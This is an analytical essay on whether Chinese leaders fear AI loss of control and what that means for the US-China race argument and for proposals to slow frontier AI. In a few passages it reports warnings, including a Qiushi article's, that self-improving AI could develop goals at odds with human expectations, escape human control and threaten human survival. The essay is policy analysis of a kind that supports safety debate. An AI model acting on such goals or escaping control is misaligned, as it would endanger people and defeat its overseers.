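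The state might not stop even the release of a dangerous model. Zakaria said in July 2026 that the government seemed to have no system for recognising such a model before its developer published it. His colleague Irene Zhang partly disagreed. She thought regulators were probably in close contact with the laboratories and knew more about new models than the official tests would reveal. Such informal contact could let the state step in quickly, but it does not limit research. Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models, but she could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to keep valuable technology at home.

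The newspaper's report that the government had shelved the national AI law has held up best. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed a draft and referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the model laws, argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. She expected lawmakers to add AI provisions to other laws first, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, and eventually to write a comprehensive law.

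Events since then have supported her. In August 2026 legislators reviewed a revision of the road safety law that included a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On 6 November they adopted several other laws and ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, but China still had no national AI law.

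The government now says it wants a comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI, together with safety standards that cover the whole life of a system. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) gave no date for a draft. IT Home (IT之家, 2026) reported that the agency had made a similar promise in July, at a press conference where its spokesman also praised the enormous new models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Economist reported that the planners favoured developing AI quickly in 2024, so a law they help write may promote AI as much as it restrains it.

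## How the claim is used in arguments about racing China

The Economist wrote its 2024 article against a common argument in Western debates about AI, that Chinese developers work without strong safeguards and compete so fiercely that the West cannot risk slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing a version of it from people who themselves fear losing control of AI. They reason that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't because China won't slow down too.

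### Who makes the race argument

American technology executives have cited competition with China to oppose regulation for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In 2024 his firm paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". These examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which argues that the race story benefits the companies that promote it. Transformer is not neutral in this dispute, since its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks, but the statements it cites are public.

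Politicians of both American parties talk in similar terms. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that President Trump, when asked about a slowdown, also answered that America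 was leading China and should stay ahead.

Some of these people would hold their position even if China were very careful. Andreessen fears a Chinese victory, and China could win even if its models were perfectly safe. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted a large American lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to make superintelligence safe. Evidence that Xi worries about AI directly counters only the charge that China is reckless.

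### The reply

The Economist answered that China has its own doomers and that their influence is growing. Other writers have given the same answer using different evidence. Blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a TIME article to show that China is also debating whether it can put safety first without losing to America. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the official summary of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2026 that the two countries' shared concern about loss of control was a reason to begin talks on moderating the speed of AI development.

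*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the fullest collection of such evidence. MIRI is an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The memo opens with Xi's July 2026 warning about loss of control. It also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". The officials in the memo ask for rules, warning systems and international cooperation, but none of them offers to slow China's own AI development. Zeng Yi is the only person in it who has signed a call for a pause.

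To show that the West could slow down safely, the reply needs four claims to be true:

1. Chinese leaders worry about AI.
2. They worry about losing control of it, and not only about censorship, jobs or leaked data.
3. This worry leads them to accept limits that cost China something.
4. China would therefore slow down if others did, or keep an agreement to do so.

### What China's leaders worry about

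The evidence that Chinese leaders worry about AI is strong enough to refute the claim that China ignores safety. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". It pointed out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for such risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, had called the results similar to his company's.

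The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The newspaper suggested that this was because Chinese companies have concentrated on useful products, most leading chatbots are free, and many people associate new technology with rising living standards. The state may also be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

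But this is mostly evidence about the public, and Xi could be more worried than they are. The New York Times also quoted his January 2026 warning about things spiralling out of control, though analysts disagree about whether he meant AI. The public's optimism still matters because a government that wanted to hold AI back for fear of extinction would find little public demand for doing so, and would have to restrain an industry it has taught people to admire.

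The evidence that the worry includes loss of control was weak in 2024 and is much stronger now. Besides Xi's keynote, the best evidence is a November 2026 article in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

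### Whether the worry leads to costly limits

Chinese rules restrict what companies may offer the public but place almost no limits on research, so evidence that China accepts burdensome limits on AI has to come mainly from what companies do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments. The China Media Project found that ten of them later contributed to national standards under which testers check, among other things, whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. It concluded that the standards probably reflect what the commitments mean by "safety", so a company could keep them without doing anything about runaway AI.

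Chinese laboratories are openly pursuing the kind of AI that Qiushi warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who describes himself as an outlier on this question, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can later build on American companies' work on the hard problems of alignment and security. If he is right, they may take the danger seriously and still do little about it themselves.

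None of this proves that the Chinese state is racing towards superintelligence. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led race would need, and that its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race, but say it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Even if the Chinese state is not racing, it may still be unwilling to stop its companies from doing so.

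### The LessWrong dispute

The 2025 LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* argued that China's progress had discredited beliefs held by many people worried about AI. It collected confident predictions that China lacked the resources or the interest to compete, including a podcast remark by Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. When a commenter asked what people had been wrong about, the author pointed to Leahy's remark. In another exchange, the author cited a narrower failed prediction, that "the ccp is scared of AI".

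Several replies distinguished China's ability in AI from its intentions. One commenter granted that people had underestimated Chinese AI and had not expected it to be so open, but said that China's refusal to join a pause was still the author's own theory. Another observed that a government can want excellent chatbots without believing in AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom the post had also criticised, said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's success did not show that "China" was racing, just as the efforts of some American companies did not show that the American government was. He thought a real race would involve something dramatic, such as bringing large amounts of computing power into state projects, but he accepted that DeepSeek had probably made the party more interested in AGI.

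Leahy answered that only American companies were stoking the race when he spoke, and that others had since joined it. The author was unpersuaded, arguing that China had caught up whether or not anyone called it a race, and that its labs were clearly not pausing.

The commenters were right that the quality of Chinese models is not evidence of what the party fears. Leaders can fear a technology and still fund it, as American and Soviet leaders did with nuclear weapons. But the author had a point that the fear did not keep China out of the competition. Anyone who expected it to was wrong, and people could make the same mistake about Xi's more recent warnings.

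### Whether China would join a slowdown

The best evidence on this question is China's reaction to an actual proposal. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, or "pace the frontier". He also wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, because he thought America could slow down only as far as its lead allowed. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

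Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that Beijing was objecting mainly to the attack on the Communist Party that came with the proposal, and not to slowing down as such. Beijing had made no official response when Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said over the summer that safety might require a slower pace. Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy specialists about Amodei's motives and about whether the plan could work. Some influential people in China's AI policy community told them privately that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response, but the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

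This makes Chinese participation conceivable, but there is a strong reason to doubt it, which is that a state can fear AI and fear falling behind even more. Sheehan told Thompson that the United States and China are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual restraint but neither wants to hold back alone. China's position as the follower may make this worse. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes the historical claim that countries slightly behind in a technology race accept the greatest risks to catch up. If that holds for AI, China's leaders could become more afraid of it without becoming more cautious.

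It also matters who is ahead when everyone slows down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Chinese diplomats have floated a "pause", according to 1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence*, a summary of reporting by The Economist. But a country that is behind could want a pause for reasons unrelated to safety. The Economist wrote in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that a formal agreement to share safety tests would probably require invasive inspections. China has not shown that it would admit inspectors.

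Talk of safety can also be diplomacy, though Xi has raised the subject with party leaders at home too. A July 2026 column, *America’s quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, therefore went too far when it joked that Xi singing a hippy anthem at the Shanghai conference would be about as good a guide to China's real ambitions as an official speech. Still, the agreements China has joined so far have required little of it, and it could join them all without delaying any of its models. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as the United States did, and co-sponsored an American-led resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in 2024, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

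Direct talks with Washington have gone further, but have not produced an agreement to slow down. When Xi visited in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. After meeting Xi again in November, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short account of that meeting gives little more detail.

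### Replies that do not depend on Chinese fear

Some critics of the race argument make a case that does not depend on Xi's views. Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the safety rules under discussion in America, mostly testing and disclosure, would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. If America can train a model ten times bigger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger under those rules. He conceded that much stricter rules might matter once China can make enough chips of its own, perhaps in the 2030s.

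Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, extends this reasoning to a slowdown. He puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research, so the United States could slow down without losing its position. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its computing power and America cannot, both of which Parrack discusses. Relying on chip controls to protect America's advantage also makes a Chinese agreement harder to get, because Chinese state media cited the controls in Amodei's plan as proof that a slowdown was meant to contain China.
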